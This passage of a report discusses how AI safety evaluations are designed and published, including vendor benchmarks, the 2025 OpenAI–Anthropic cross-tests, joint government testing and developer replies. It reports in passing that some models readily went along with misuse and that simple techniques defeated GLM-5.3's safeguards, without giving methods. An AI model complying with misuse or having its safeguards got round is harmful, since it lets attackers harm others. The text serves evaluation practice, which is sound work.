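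More detailed reporting would also have prevented some confusion about the altered copy's refusal rate. Tom's Hardware gives it as 6%, while other outlets reported 3%, 2% and 12% on three separate sets of requests. The 6% is probably the average of those three, 5.7%, rounded up. Each figure is defensible, but a reader who sees only one can't tell how much refusals varied with the requests.

#### Security vendors

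Security companies often compare AI models with systems they sell. Aisle claimed in June 2026 that its agents outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios. Semgrep's system also came first in Semgrep's own test of access-control flaws. Such results may well be right, since a system built for one job should beat a general-purpose model at it. But a vendor knows its own product better than the others it tests, and it can choose not to publish tests its product loses.

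Vendors can reduce this suspicion by letting someone else choose the tasks and by inviting each rival to configure its own entry. They should also say how many comparisons they ran, because a company that runs ten and publishes only the three it won has misled its customers even if all three are accurate.

### Testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different arrangement in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the companies' APIs, and each relaxed some of its own external safeguards so that filters wouldn't interrupt the tests. Both published their findings on 27 August.

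Some of the results were awkward for the company that reported them. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were, overall, aligned as well as or better than its own models, though it was more worried about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Praise for a rival's models is stronger evidence than criticism of them because a company has no commercial reason to invent it.

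The exchange had limits as a comparison. The companies didn't aim for exact like-for-like results, partly because each knew its own models much better than the other's. The tests mostly covered misbehaviour and refusals, so they don't show which models were better at hacking. All the models were hosted and are now old. Most importantly, the exchange depended on consent. Anthropic needed OpenAI's help to get past OpenAI's filters, but it needed nothing from Z.ai to test GLM-5.3. In an equivalent exchange, Z.ai's staff could have run the same attacks on Claude with its safeguards relaxed.

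Joint testing by governments can also limit the influence of any one tester. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and AISI lists joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 that December, both before release. In July 2026, the two countries assessed a Chinese model, Kimi K3, under the same partnership.

Two institutes can catch each other's mistakes, and either can object to an exaggerated conclusion. But a joint report isn't two independent tests. If the institutes share the tasks, set-up and grading, a fault in any of these will affect both institutes' results. They also come from allied countries that depend on many of the same American developers. The K3 evaluation would have been more convincing if the institutes had run the same plan separately, published both sets of scores and explained any differences.

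### The developer's reply

A developer can often spot errors that an outside tester can't. For example, Z.ai could have told a tester that GLM-5.3 treats an unrecognised effort setting as "max", or that its mathematics prompt raises scores. So letting the developer reply before publication is both courteous and an easy way to check accuracy.

The record on giving developers a chance to respond is poor. CAISI includes no response from DeepSeek in its V4 Pro evaluation and doesn't say whether it asked for one. It is also unclear whether Z.ai saw Anthropic's figures in advance, or whether Moonshot saw those of the two institutes. In August, Z.ai said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests and was limiting the most sensitive uses to vetted security partners, according to eWeek. That statement came about six weeks before Anthropic's report, so it doesn't answer the finding that simple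 techniques defeated those safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic were in a better position in 2025 because each had agreed to the tests, knew the publication date and could prepare a response. The developers in the joint government tests of 2024 also knew about the testing, since they had provided the models before release.

Evaluators have reasons to be careful about giving advance notice to developers, who might use the time to delay the report, threaten legal action or prepare a publicity campaign. The developer of a hosted product might also block the specific attacks and then announce that the findings are out of date. Customers would benefit from the fix, but the report would no longer describe the product they can buy.

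The evaluator could send the developer the findings and settings two weeks before a fixed publication date, correct any factual errors, and print the reply in full with a note on whether anything had changed since the test. If the developer fixes a hosted product in that time, the evaluator can test it again and report both dates. A quick fix helps less with an open-weight model, because copies people have already downloaded will still have the weakness. In that case, the evaluator should tell the developer enough to improve the next version, but keep working attack methods out of the public report.
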